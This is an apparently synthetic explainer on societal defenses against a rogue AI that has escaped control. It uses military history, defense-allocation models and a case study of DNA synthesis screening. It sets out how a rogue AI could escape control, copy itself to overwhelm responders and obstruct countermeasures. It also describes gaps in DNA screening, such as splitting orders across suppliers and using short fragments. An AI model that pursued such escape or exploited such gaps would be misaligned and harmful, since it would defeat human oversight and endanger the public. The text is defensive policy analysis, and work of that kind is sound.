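# Are societal defenses against rogue AI fixed fortifications or mobile reserves?

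## Fortified lines, reserves and the comparison with AI defense

Societal defenses against rogue AI are the measures governments, companies and public services use to try to prevent or limit large-scale harm from an AI system that has escaped human control. They are separate from safeguards such as training a model to behave well or monitoring it inside the company that built it, and they matter most when those safeguards have failed or someone has removed them. Some are in place before anything goes wrong, such as the checks DNA manufacturers run to catch orders for dangerous genetic material. Others are teams, supplies and computing capacity deployed after a breach. Military writers have long debated a similar choice between fortifying the ground an enemy may cross and keeping troops free to meet the enemy wherever it appears.

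A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against human interests. Its training may have given it goals that its developers never intended, or a person may have deliberately built or instructed it to escape control. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research to which more than 100 experts contributed, discusses both possibilities. It defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. If a rogue system copies itself to a rented server and the hosting company deletes it the same afternoon, that is not a loss of control, because the company regained control easily. Whether such an incident grows into a loss of control depends partly on how much the system can reach and how soon people act.

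Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch them first. Bengio and colleagues say these abilities include evading oversight, carrying out long plans and preventing people from taking countermeasures. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems showed early signs of such abilities, but not at the level needed for loss of control. They also reported that the length of task an AI agent could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such judgments quickly become outdated.

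They use the broader term "societal resilience" for the defenses themselves, meaning the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks from AI. Their examples include DNA synthesis screening, segmented computer networks, stockpiled medicines, offline backups and incident response protocols. They drew these from precedents that did not involve AI, and found little concrete evidence of how well any of them would work against AI-related harm. This shortage is one reason to look at military history, where fixed fortifications and mobile reserves both have a long record. The comparison shows which conditions to look for, though it proves nothing by itself.

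### Walls, garrisons and reserves

A fixed line is a defense set up in advance to block one route of attack, or at least make it harder. A route of attack is a way of causing harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or the release of a pathogen. A mobile reserve is defensive capacity that the defender holds back until the attacker has committed to a route, and then sends there.

In the 1820s, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz examined both fortified lines and reserves in *On War*. He thought little of long fortified lines, because a ditch and a rampart stop nobody unless troops defend them with fire, and an army's fire covers only a small part of a frontier. An attacker can therefore march around a line short enough to man properly, or break through a longer one where the garrison is thin. Manning the line also ties down troops who might be more useful elsewhere. He had a similar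 view of the cordon, a chain of posts meant to cover a whole district directly, which he thought could resist only a weak attack.

He thought cordons had some use. The Great Wall of China made raids harder and therefore rarer, which he considered a considerable gain against neighbors who raid constantly. The mistake was to rely on such a barrier against a main army. Barriers against AI should be judged the same way. A check that a very capable system could get around may still stop many clumsier attempts, so showing that a way around exists does not show that the check is worthless.

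He rated fortresses much higher because they combined walls with a force that could attack, a combination that the popular contrast between walls and reserves tends to hide. A fortress's passive effect was to shelter the town and stores inside, and its active effect came from the garrison, which could attack a passing enemy. An invader could usually find a road around the walls, so without a garrison the fortress would have been little more than an obstacle. But the invader could not safely leave six or ten thousand men free to act in its rear, so it had to detach troops to surround the fortress.

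He thought an enemy could bypass almost any position, and that exceptions such as the isthmus of Perekop, which joins Crimea to the mainland, were too rare to build a theory on. The Russian army under Lascy got around even the Perekop defenses in 1737 and again in 1738. An isthmus like this is a chokepoint, a place or step that many or all routes must pass through, so that one barrier covers them all. Much of the argument for controlling advanced AI chips rests on the belief that the chips are a chokepoint.

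Clausewitz was more skeptical of strategic reserves than a modern reader might expect. A strategic reserve exists for unforeseen events, so its value depends on how uncertain the defender is about the enemy's next move. He thought this uncertainty was large on a battlefield, where any wood may hide a column, but small in the movements of whole armies, because newspapers usually reported an invader's line of advance before anyone fired a shot. He therefore considered a force held back from the decisive battle wasted. His example was Prussia in 1806, which left 20,000 men in Brandenburg, too far away to reach the river Saale in time to help, and another 25,000 farther east whom it planned to mobilize later.

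The case for a reserve against rogue AI looks stronger by Clausewitz's own test than the case he rejected, because an intruder in a computer network, or a pathogen spreading before the first diagnosis, gives far less warning than an army did in 1806. His other objection, that a reserve contributes nothing if it arrives after the outcome is decided, still applies.

### France in 1940 and Normandy in 1944

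The Maginot Line is the standard example of a fixed defense that failed, but it largely held where the Germans attacked it. It was a string of linked concrete fortifications, minefields and ditches that, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, ran along the whole French-German border from Basel in Switzerland to Longwy, near Luxembourg. The main German thrust in May 1940 went through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, which French planners had thought impassable for a large armored force, and crossed the Meuse at Sedan and Dinant. The Allied armies of the north had meanwhile advanced into Belgium to meet the attack they expected. As late as 13 May, French headquarters could not tell whether the main German effort was aimed at the left end of the Maginot Line or at Brussels.

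On 16 May Winston Churchill, Britain's new prime minister, flew to Paris and asked the French commander, General Maurice Gamelin, where his strategic reserve was. By Churchill's account, Gamelin answered "Aucune" (none). Gamelin did say that eight or nine divisions could still come from quiet parts of the front, and as many again from Africa over the next two or three weeks. That night Churchill telegraphed London that it would take at least four days to bring up twenty divisions. Four days later German armor entered Abbeville, near the Channel coast, and cut off the armies in the north.

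So the line had an open end, with no reserve behind the gap. The lack of a reserve astonished Churchill. He thought a fortified line was meant to save troops on one stretch of the frontier so that the army could hold more of them in reserve, but France had built the line without keeping a reserve.

A reserve can also fail because it is released too late or delayed on the way. Before the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944, German commanders quarreled over where to keep their armored divisions. Gerd von Rundstedt, who commanded in the west, and the tank general Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg wanted them inland, free to strike together once the main landing was clear. Erwin Rommel had fought under Allied air attack in North Africa and expected aircraft to stop the tanks on the roads, so he wanted them close to the beaches. Hitler divided the armor between the two schemes and kept some divisions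 under his own headquarters, which released them only on the afternoon of the landing. Air attacks then slowed their march, as Rommel had feared. Bengio and colleagues list the ability to prevent countermeasures among the requirements for loss of control. An AI with that ability could obstruct a response team as Allied aircraft obstructed the tanks, for example by controlling the networks over which the team receives its orders.

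### Two questions that the comparison runs together

Calling a defense a line or a reserve describes both when the defender commits it (in advance or after the attack has begun) and how much it covers (one route or many). In land warfare, defenses committed in advance usually cover one route and those committed later can cover many, because fortifications are fixed and troops can move. Defenses against AI often don't follow this pattern.

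Route-independent protection is a measure fixed in advance that works however the attack arrives. The fortress blocked one road, but it also protected the stores inside from an enemy arriving by any road. A hospital that keeps a copy of its records disconnected from every network can restore them whether the intruder used a stolen password, a software flaw or an infected email. Clean indoor air reduces the spread of airborne pathogens in general, including any not yet identified.

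| | Covers one route | Covers many or all routes |
|---|---|---|
| In place before the attack | Fixed line: DNA synthesis screening | Route-independent protection: offline backups |
| Committed after the attack begins | Stockpiled vaccine, shipped to an outbreak | Mobile reserve: responders and computing capacity free to work on any incident |

Mobility alone is not enough. Trucks can carry the vaccine stockpile to any city, but it doesn't protect against diseases the vaccine does not match or help a city without power. The resilience framework instead groups these measures by four functions. Bengio and colleagues place restoring offline backups under recovery because people use them after the harm, but this works only if someone made the copies beforehand.

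Breadth is also a matter of degree. Backups do not stop a pathogen, and clean air does not stop one that spreads through drinking water. Even a broad passive defense usually leaves some gap that people must defend. The Dutch could flood the low country around Holland, leaving an invader only a few narrow dykes to advance along. In 1672 this flooded line held off a French army of 40,000 to 50,000 men, but in 1787 a Prussian force of about 25,000 overcame the same system, taking the inner line in a single day. The Dutch flooded the land both times. One difference was that the Prince of Orange directed the first defense and a commission ran the second.

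*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) argued that American policy relied on two defenses, export controls on chips and the safeguards companies build into their models, and that these cannot keep up with a technology that is cheap to copy and spreads quickly over the internet. Nouri called for a third defense, AI that detects and responds to attacks in real time, and compared it to an immune system.

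The picture fits a defense that patrols everywhere and gathers where it finds an infection, but several of Nouri's own examples guard one fixed target each. An AI model that compares every order at a DNA manufacturer with a database of pathogen fragments makes an existing checkpoint faster. A model trained on the normal readings of a power grid watches only that grid. Banks already use AI to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, which Nouri cites as an early success, but those systems guard only payments. Putting AI into a defense can shorten its response time, the interval from a breach to effective counteraction, without extending the defense to any new routes of attack.

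### What to ask of a defense

The military cases suggest asking whether an attacker can bypass a given defense against rogue AI, and what the attacker would risk by doing so. An open flank matters less if passing through it exposes the attacker to a garrison. The cases also suggest asking whether the defense gives warning. Defenders learn where to send help when an attacker has to break a barrier in plain view, but not when the attacker can quietly walk around it.

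The value of a mobile reserve depends partly on how fast it can respond compared with the speed of the attack. On 15 May 1940, the day before he went to Paris, Churchill assured the French premier that offensives halt for supplies after five or six days, as the German offensive of March 1918 had done. Against an offensive like that, four days to gather the divisions might have been quick enough. But the tanks of 1940 covered thirty or forty miles a day and did not halt on that schedule.

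The comparison with armies is weakest on whether many simultaneous attacks could exhaust the defense. An army that sends troops against a flank has fewer left to fight at the front, but a rogue AI with enough computing power could run copies of itself against several targets, each copy as skilled as the first. A reserve sized for one breach might then face ten. Defenders can copy their own AI systems too, but not spare power transformers or doses of vaccine, so the stock of such supplies limits any recovery that depends on them.

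## The arithmetic of guarding many routes

Simple models can show how much a defender loses by spreading resources over many routes of attack, how much a shared reserve saves, and what happens when an attacker strikes in several places at once. Most of the numbers in the models here are made up for easy arithmetic, so the results don't estimate how likely a real attack is to succeed.

### Dividing a fixed budget

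Suppose a defender must divide a budget B in advance among n routes. An attack does the same damage by any route, a unit of money buys the same protection on each, and the attacker can see the whole allocation before choosing. The attacker then takes the least protected route, so the defender does best by spending B/n on each. With 12 units and four routes, that means three units per route. If the defender moves one unit from the second route to the first, the attacker takes the second route, which now has only two.

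Protection at the point of attack therefore shrinks as the number of routes grows. The same 12 units give one unit per route if there are 12 routes, and a quarter of a unit if there are 48. Clausewitz raised this objection to the cordon.

*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell 2007) takes as its baseline independent sites like these, where money spent on one site has no effect on any other. A follow-up, *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell 2009), deals with sites of unequal value. In Blotto games, two players divide forces among several battlefields, and the solutions are usually very complicated and involve randomizing. But when the defender must commit first, the solution is simple. The defender uses its budget to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible, and has no reason to randomize.

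For example, suppose each unit of money spent on a route halves the chance that an attack by that route succeeds, and that with no defenses an attack would do damage of 8 by one route and 2 by the other. The defender should spend the first two units on the more dangerous route, which lowers the expected damage there from 8 to 2, and then divide the rest evenly between the two.

This leveling requires knowing what the attacker wants. Powell's 2007 paper also covers a defender who is unsure which targets terrorists prefer. That uncertainty is greater with a rogue AI, because a terrorist group usually has a record of statements and past attacks, while an AI system may have goals that its developers never intended.

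The same paper considers threats that can be deliberate or natural, such as bioterrorism and ordinary outbreaks of new diseases. Money spent on detecting disease can pay for itself even if nobody ever attacks, because it also helps against natural outbreaks. But the best place to spend it may differ between the two threats, since a natural outbreak, unlike an attacker, does not target the least protected city.

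### Parallel routes and steps in series

The routes so far are in parallel, since any one of them leads to the harm, while the steps within a route are in series, since the attacker has to complete them all. Suppose a defender has three checks, each of which independently stops half of all attempts. If the defender puts all three on different steps of one route, an attempt on that route gets through with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. If the defender puts one check on each of three parallel routes, an attacker who tries one route succeeds half the time, and an attacker who tries all three succeeds on at least one of them seven times in eight.

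The multiplication works only if the checks fail independently. If one stolen password opens all three, three checks stop an attacker who has it no better than one would.

*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) uses one measure of the defender's exposure for both arrangements. In its game, neither side sees the other's choices, and whoever commits more force to a target wins it. Exposure is n if the defender must hold all n targets, and 1/n if the attacker must win all n. Suppose preserving the network is worth eight times as much to the defender as breaking it is to the attacker. If the defender must hold four targets, it can expect to keep half of that value after the cost of defense. If it must hold eight, it can expect to keep nothing. If the attacker must win all four targets, the defender can expect to keep about 97 percent.

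The best strategies also depend on how many targets the attacker must win. If losing any one target is fatal to the defender, the attacker strikes only one, but the defender has to arm them all. In Kovenock and Roberson's solution, the defender arms them equally, so an even split can still be optimal when the attacker cannot see the defenses, although the overall level of force now varies at random. If the attacker must win every target, the defender puts its force at a single target and the attacker has to be strong at all of them.

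Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, found that a defender's payoff falls to zero once there are enough fronts to hold, even if defense is easier than attack on every one. In their model, the defender sometimes gives up without spending anything.

These results change if all the routes share a step, known as a chokepoint. In the example with 12 units of money and four routes, if each unit halves the attacker's chance of success, an even spread puts three units on each route and leaves the attacker a one in eight chance. Spending all 12 units at a shared step reduces that chance to one in 4,096. Even if money were only a third as effective there, the chance would be one in 16, half of what the even spread allows.

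In Powell's 2007 paper, the defender can also put money into border defense, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site at once if they succeed. But if the defender in this example spends everything on the chokepoint and a fifth route skips the shared step, the attacker is certain to succeed, however strong the chokepoint is. Even Perekop had a way around it, so a prudent defender keeps some money back.

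### How much a shared reserve saves

A reserve avoids dividing the budget among n routes. If the defender holds back all 12 units and sends them to whichever of the four routes is attacked, the attacker faces 12 units instead of three. If the attacker uses all four routes at once, the reserve has to split into four groups of three and loses its advantage over fixed defenses. The size of reserve a society needs therefore depends heavily on how often emergencies coincide.

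Retailers face a similar problem when they must stock several shops before they know what customers will buy. *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem* (Eppen, 1979) compares separate stocks with a single shared one. If demand at each location follows the same normal distribution (bell curve) and is unrelated to demand elsewhere, the expected costs of surplus and shortage grow only with the square root of the number of locations the shared stock serves. This happens because low demand in one place often offsets high demand in another.

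The same reasoning applies to emergency responders or spare equipment. Suppose each of n sectors, such as hospitals or power companies, needs an amount that averages m and has a standard deviation of s. To be reasonably safe, a sector with its own garrison holds the average plus a margin of z standard deviations. The totals are:

- separate garrisons: n(m + zs)
- one shared reserve: nm + zs√n

The square root appears because the variances of independent needs add, so the standard deviation of the total is s√n. With 16 sectors, m = s = 1 and z = 2, separate garrisons require 16 × 3 = 48 units, while a shared reserve requires 16 + 2 × 4 = 24. All the saving comes from the safety margin, which falls from 32 units to 8. The average need is still 16 units.

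The smaller reserve is also less likely to leave someone short. Under the bell curve, a margin of two standard deviations is enough about 98 percent of the time. The shared reserve therefore has a 98 percent chance of being large enough, and so does each separate garrison, but the chance that all 16 garrisons have enough is only about 69 percent.

Correlation reduces the saving, as Eppen also showed. If the needs of any two sectors have a correlation of just 0.2, the shared reserve has to grow from 24 units to 32. If all sectors need help together, it has to be 48, the same as the separate garrisons. Shop customers rarely coordinate their demand, but an attacker who knows that the sectors share a reserve has a good reason to hit them all at once, so a correlation estimated from past accidents may be much too low.

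Rare but enormous emergencies also make sharing less valuable. *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*, by Bimpikis and Markakis, replaces the bell curve with distributions in which extreme demand is much more common. Extremes become more frequent as a number α falls below 2, its value for the bell curve. Sharing across n sectors then divides the total safety margin by n^((α − 1)/α). For 16 sectors, this is a factor of 4 under the bell curve, about 2.5 when α is 1.5, and 1.6 when α is 1.2, which the paper cites for book sales at Amazon. If the separate garrisons still held 48 units, a shared reserve would need about 36 in the last case. Large cyberattacks and epidemics may well follow a similar pattern to book sales, since a few cases can account for much of the total.

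### Whether the reserve arrives in time

Bimpikis and Markakis point out that studies of shared stock typically ignore the extra cost of supplying distant places from a central location. For a defensive reserve, the time it takes to reach those places matters most. A simple condition shows how much time the defender has.

Suppose each breach starts at size A, measured for instance in infected computers or infected people, and doubles every d days until someone counters it. A reserve of size R can contain breaches up to a combined size of R. If k breaches begin together and a fixed line holds up their growth for L days, their combined size after t days is kA × 2^((t − L)/d). Setting that equal to R gives the longest response time T that still allows the reserve to succeed:

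T ≤ L + d · log₂(R/(kA))

The logarithm counts how many times the breaches can double before they outgrow the reserve. If R = 50, A = 10, the doubling time is one day and a line adds no delay, a single breach can double 2.3 times, so the reserve has 2.3 days. Two simultaneous breaches leave 1.3 days, and four leave 0.3 days, or about eight hours. Five match the reserve at the start and leave the defender no time.

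A larger reserve helps little. Doubling R to 100 gains only one day, because the breaches double again in one more day. To gain a week through size alone, the reserve would have to be 128 times as large. A line that delays the attack by a week gains the same seven days if the defender notices the attack when it reaches the line, but gains nothing if the defender notices only after the line has given way. Slowing the growth also helps, since a doubling time of two days instead of one turns 2.3 days into 4.6.

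In this model, an attacker with a fixed force gains nothing by splitting it. A reserve of 50 has 0.3 days to stop 40 soldiers, whether they arrive together or in four columns of 10. But an AI system of size 10 that makes three more copies of itself grows to 40, which cuts the defender's time from 2.3 days to 0.3. Each further copy cuts that time more, as long as the attacker can find computers to run the copies on. To keep the same amount of time, the reserve must double whenever the number of copies doubles.

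The model favors the defender by assuming that a reserve can split as easily as an attacker can. A single specialist laboratory cannot be in four places at once, so even an attacker with a fixed force may gain by spreading out. But the model is too pessimistic about how breaches grow, because real ones slow down when they run out of computers or people to infect. Doubling and response times differ greatly between cyber intrusions and disease outbreaks, so a reserve that is fast enough for one may be far too slow for the other.

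### Why growing investment can favor attackers first

AI may increase what both attackers and defenders can do. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) examines who gains if both sides grow equally, using models of a ground invasion and of the search for software flaws. In both models, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

In their invasion model, the defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. The attacker must outnumber the defenders at a point to break through, and only a limited number of troops can usefully fight there. For example, a front might have ten points, with room for one unit of attackers at each, and it might take two attackers to overcome each defender. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker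 sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 in the fighting and gets 0.8 through. If each side has five units, the defender has half a unit at each point, exactly enough to stop the one unit that the attacker can send there.

The software model concerns zero days, which are exploitable flaws that the software's developers and users do not yet know about. Both sides search at random, and any flaw the defender finds becomes useless to the attacker. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds five, the attacker can expect half of its five to be unknown to the defender. If each side finds all ten, the attacker has none left to exploit. The formulas in Garfinkel and Dafoe give the following results when both sides invest equally.

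| Units invested by each side | Force that breaks through a ten-point front | Usable flaws for the attacker, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When investment is low, the defender leaves gaps, and a stronger attacker can exploit more of them. When investment is high, the defender has covered nearly everything, so an attacker that grows further finds few gaps to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to the Maginot Line, which France left open at one end partly because of the cost. They think it plausible that the defense would have done better in a war where both sides had twice the resources.

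The pattern holds only if full coverage is possible and a fully covered point is nearly safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that full coverage is probably impossible in missile defense. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them because they would get in each other's way. If each interceptor stops its target half the time and every surviving missile strikes the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce five strikes on average, and 100 against 100 produce 50, so equal growth on both sides favors the attacker at every scale.

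Some defenses against AI may behave more like missile defense than like a front. If a filter misses a fixed share of harmful requests, an attacker who makes a hundred times as many attempts gets a hundred times as many through. Giving the filter more computing power helps only if that lowers the share it misses.

The general model also has only one round, so it cannot represent a reserve that arrives during the fight. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that adding reinforcements to the invasion model did not appear to change the pattern. They expected the pattern to hold in models with several rounds too, but had not explored this in depth. Their result is therefore better evidence about completing a line of defense than about whether to build a reserve.

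### When the list of routes is unknown or growing

Both models assume a fixed number of points to defend. Mozilla has since offered some support for this assumption in software. Its *The zero-days are numbered*, from April 2026, reported that the Firefox 150 browser fixed 271 security flaws that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had helped find. Firefox 148 had included 22 such fixes from work with an older Claude model. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that people could find but the new model could not. It had also seen no flaw that a leading human researcher could not have found. It concluded that the flaws are finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all.

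We can't tell from the number of repaired flaws how many remain, though, and programmers keep adding code. Mozilla itself warned that AI-written programs could become too complex for people to understand, and that new flaws could appear at least as fast as better tools find old ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise expected automation to favor defenders decisively only if flaws were found faster than new ones were created.

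In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) proved results for both finite and growing lists of weaknesses. They studied attacks on AI systems themselves, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document, but the mathematics applies to any list of weaknesses. If the list is finite, the defender eventually fixes everything on it, provided testing always has some minimum chance of finding each remaining weakness, repairs work, and later changes do not undo them. With 1,000 weaknesses and a 10 percent chance of finding each one per round of testing, their bound guarantees at least a 99 percent chance of fixing everything within 116 rounds.

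If the list of weaknesses never stops growing, the defender can eventually fix each one and still have at least one open at every moment. An attacker who keeps searching may find it before it is fixed.

Broad repairs shorten the work. Majumdar and Chavan compare repairs that fix one weakness with repairs that fix a whole family of related ones. Suppose each round of testing picks one of 100 weaknesses at random. Fixing all 100 one at a time takes about 519 rounds on average. If they form ten equal families and a single repair covers a family, the average falls to about 29. Protection that works across many routes is appealing for the same reason, since one measure covers many weaknesses.

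Finding a weakness is also easier than removing it. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of AI in cybersecurity, stresses that defenders must fix each weakness they find with a change that is safe and compatible with a running system, often in many places. Meanwhile, attackers use their own AI against existing defenses, so each unit of defensive spending achieves less.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to organizations that lag in security. Better tools might bring a large software company close to full coverage while leaving a small hospital at the stage where growth in both attack and defense still favors the attacker. Attackers can then use the hospital to reach any system connected to it.

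An attacker can also lengthen the list by deception. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that a long Allied disinformation campaign before the Normandy landings forced German commanders to spread their troops over more of the plausible landing sites. Each false threat that the defender takes seriously raises n without the attacker having to mount a real operation.

When full coverage is out of reach, the defender has to decide how much to spend on finding weaknesses and how much on responding to break-ins. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race to find a single weakness. The defender finds it first at a rate m or, if it loses the race, repairs the damage at a rate μ. The attacker gives up searching if

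m × μ ≥ vr/c

where v is the value to the attacker of each day inside the system, r is how productively it searches and c is what a unit of searching costs. Doubling the speed of discovery and doubling the speed of repair do equally well at reaching this threshold, because a quick repair makes a break-in less worth seeking. If the attacker keeps searching anyway, faster repair has the further benefit of shortening each break-in.

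Deterrence of this kind works only against an attacker that weighs the effort of an attack against the gain, and AI changes the effort required. If AI makes an attacker's search ten times as productive, the threshold rises tenfold. A defender whose search also becomes ten times as fast only keeps pace, unless it can speed up repairs too.

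## DNA synthesis screening

DNA synthesis screening, in which companies check orders for custom DNA before shipping them, is a fixed fortification against one route of attack, building a pathogen from ordered DNA. Its supporters argue that it is also at a chokepoint, because almost anyone who wants to engineer a dangerous virus has to get synthetic DNA from somewhere.

A researcher who needs DNA uploads a sequence of letters, or nucleotides, to a company's website, and the company builds the molecule and mails it. Many virus genomes are short. The genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 nucleotides, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as the human genome. Scientists spent $300,000 to build the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002, and the same material now costs less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Staff of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit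 that funds biosecurity work, wrote this roadmap for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

Turning DNA into a working virus still takes laboratory skill. Sentinel Bio co-funded a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory work, some with help from AI models of mid-2025. The models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks involved in building a virus, although the novices who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. The roadmap predicts that this will probably be the last such trial to find no clear effect. Screening controls only the DNA, but a rogue AI would also need the skill, whether it worked through an accomplice, a deceived contractor or an automated laboratory.

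### What happens to an order

Software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that it compares both the DNA letters and the protein they encode, since different strings of letters can produce the same protein. A stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin is called a sequence of concern. Under a common rule, the software flags an order if its closest match in a comprehensive database is a sequence of concern, and clears it otherwise. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes this as a rule-out test, meant to confirm with high confidence that an order is safe. In practice, the test can rule out only known dangers and their close variants.

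The 2024 US framework asked suppliers to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides and was to shorten that length to 50 in October 2026, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). Checking shorter stretches catches smaller pieces of a pathogen, but those pieces are also more likely to appear in harmless organisms.

The supplier also checks that the customer and their institution are real and that the stated research makes sense. Until recently, an employee did this by reading through publication records, affiliations and sanctions lists. The roadmap cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18 and matched or exceeded human accuracy. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders once, AI assistance reduces the cost of the check from 7–20 percent of the order price to less than 2 percent.

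When the software flags an order, someone has to review it. Vaccine researchers have good reasons to order genes from dangerous viruses, and regulated organisms also contain plenty of harmless DNA. The reviewer can ask what the customer plans to do with the DNA, or contact the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. The supplier then ships the order or refuses it, and may report the customer to the authorities.

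### Routes that pass through the check

Sentinel Bio and its research partners assessed more than 200 other points where defenders might intervene for their roadmap, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising as DNA synthesis. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen uses synthetic DNA. Unlike an order for pipettes, an order for DNA also reveals what the customer wants to make. Long, accurate DNA is hard to manufacture, so only about 200 companies sell it. China has 33 percent of them, the United States 25 percent and the European Union 11 percent.

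This argument concerns engineered pathogens built from ordered DNA. Someone who already has a live pathogen doesn't need to order its genome, and the roadmap rates live pathogens as a comparably important chokepoint. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University made the related point to *Science* in November 2026 that scientists have many ways of altering DNA without synthesizing it from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Science* report.

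Other routes use synthetic DNA but avoid the companies that sell it by the gene. Benchtop synthesizers print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Few laboratories have them so far, but IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* predicts that future machines will be far more capable and accessible. Very short pieces of DNA are another gap, because up to five times as many companies make them as make gene-length DNA, and screening software has less to recognize in a short piece.

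Experts disagree about how short a piece of DNA must be for suppliers to skip screening it. Those consulted for *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* settled on 50 nucleotides because they thought building long sequences from much shorter pieces was possible but extremely difficult. Sentinel Bio has since become more worried, writing in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, November 2026) that new assembly techniques had made gene-length screening insufficient on its own.

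### The test of 38 suppliers

The best-known test of screening took place when US suppliers had only voluntary guidance. For *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and fragments of the toxin ricin from some of them. Law enforcement knew about the test. They placed the orders under a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology, using the office address of a nonprofit without a laboratory. They designed the orders so any supplier following the 2010 US guidance, which was still current, would detect them.

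Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers shipped influenza fragments, and together they sent enough to cover the virus several times over. Only one asked for evidence that a third party had authorized the work, and it did so because it had detected the ricin. It then shipped the influenza fragments without comment. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who screen orders voluntarily, did hardly any better. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* reports that 12 of 13 shipped the fragments.

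Edison and colleagues later went back to eight American companies outside the consortium. Their law enforcement contacts had given them a date by which officials would have spoken to every supplier, and they waited until several weeks after it. This time they ordered fragments that were easier to recognize. All eight companies shipped them, and none asked for authorization or verified the customer's identity.

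The test could not distinguish suppliers that missed the sequences from those that noticed them and shipped anyway, so it doesn't show that the software failed 36 times. Several consortium members said afterwards that they had detected the sequences but shipped them because each fragment was legal and harmless by itself. They could not see what the customer had ordered elsewhere, and they feared that asking for authorization would drive customers to less careful rivals. US law tightly controls certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that the rules cover genetic material that can directly produce an infectious select agent virus. The fragments could not do that until someone assembled them.

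So at least some companies had a working detector but no legal reason to act on it. France offers some evidence that a legal duty changes this. France regulates select agent fragments longer than 500 nucleotides, and after officials publicized the rule in 2024, Edison and colleagues saw more suppliers serving French researchers adopt screening tools. Some of these companies had previously declined even free tools.

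The test predates the newer US policies, and suppliers may have improved since. But the roadmap mentions several unpublished tests, including two from 2023 and 2024, that also found screening across the industry too weak to stop a determined buyer. Sentinel Bio's staff worked on one of them and reviewed evidence from the others.

### The US policy of November 2026

American officials have worried about mail-order DNA since at least 2006. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* recounts that a journalist from *The Guardian* had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address that year. Voluntary screening guidance followed in 2010, and the US health department later extended it to makers of benchtop DNA synthesizers (HHS, 2023). The 2024 framework required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen, but it relied on the companies' own statements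 that they did.

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with NSTM-6, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which takes full effect in October 2027. Its main change is that somebody checks the checkers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, sets out the terms in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*:

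- Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers.
- These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, verify the screening tools and run test attacks on tools and suppliers.
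- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Screening tools will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve.

Direct reporting also allows screening to provide early warning. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university.

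The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals unless they take federal money. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of the researchers behind the supplier test, welcomed the policy in *Science* and expected it to make misuse harder. According to 王, Esvelt hoped the policy would lead companies to screen all their customers, but warned that it still lets an attacker split an order among suppliers.

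Gronvall pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace machines already in laboratories, but doesn't require them to. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. A later administration could also revise the policy without Congress's approval.

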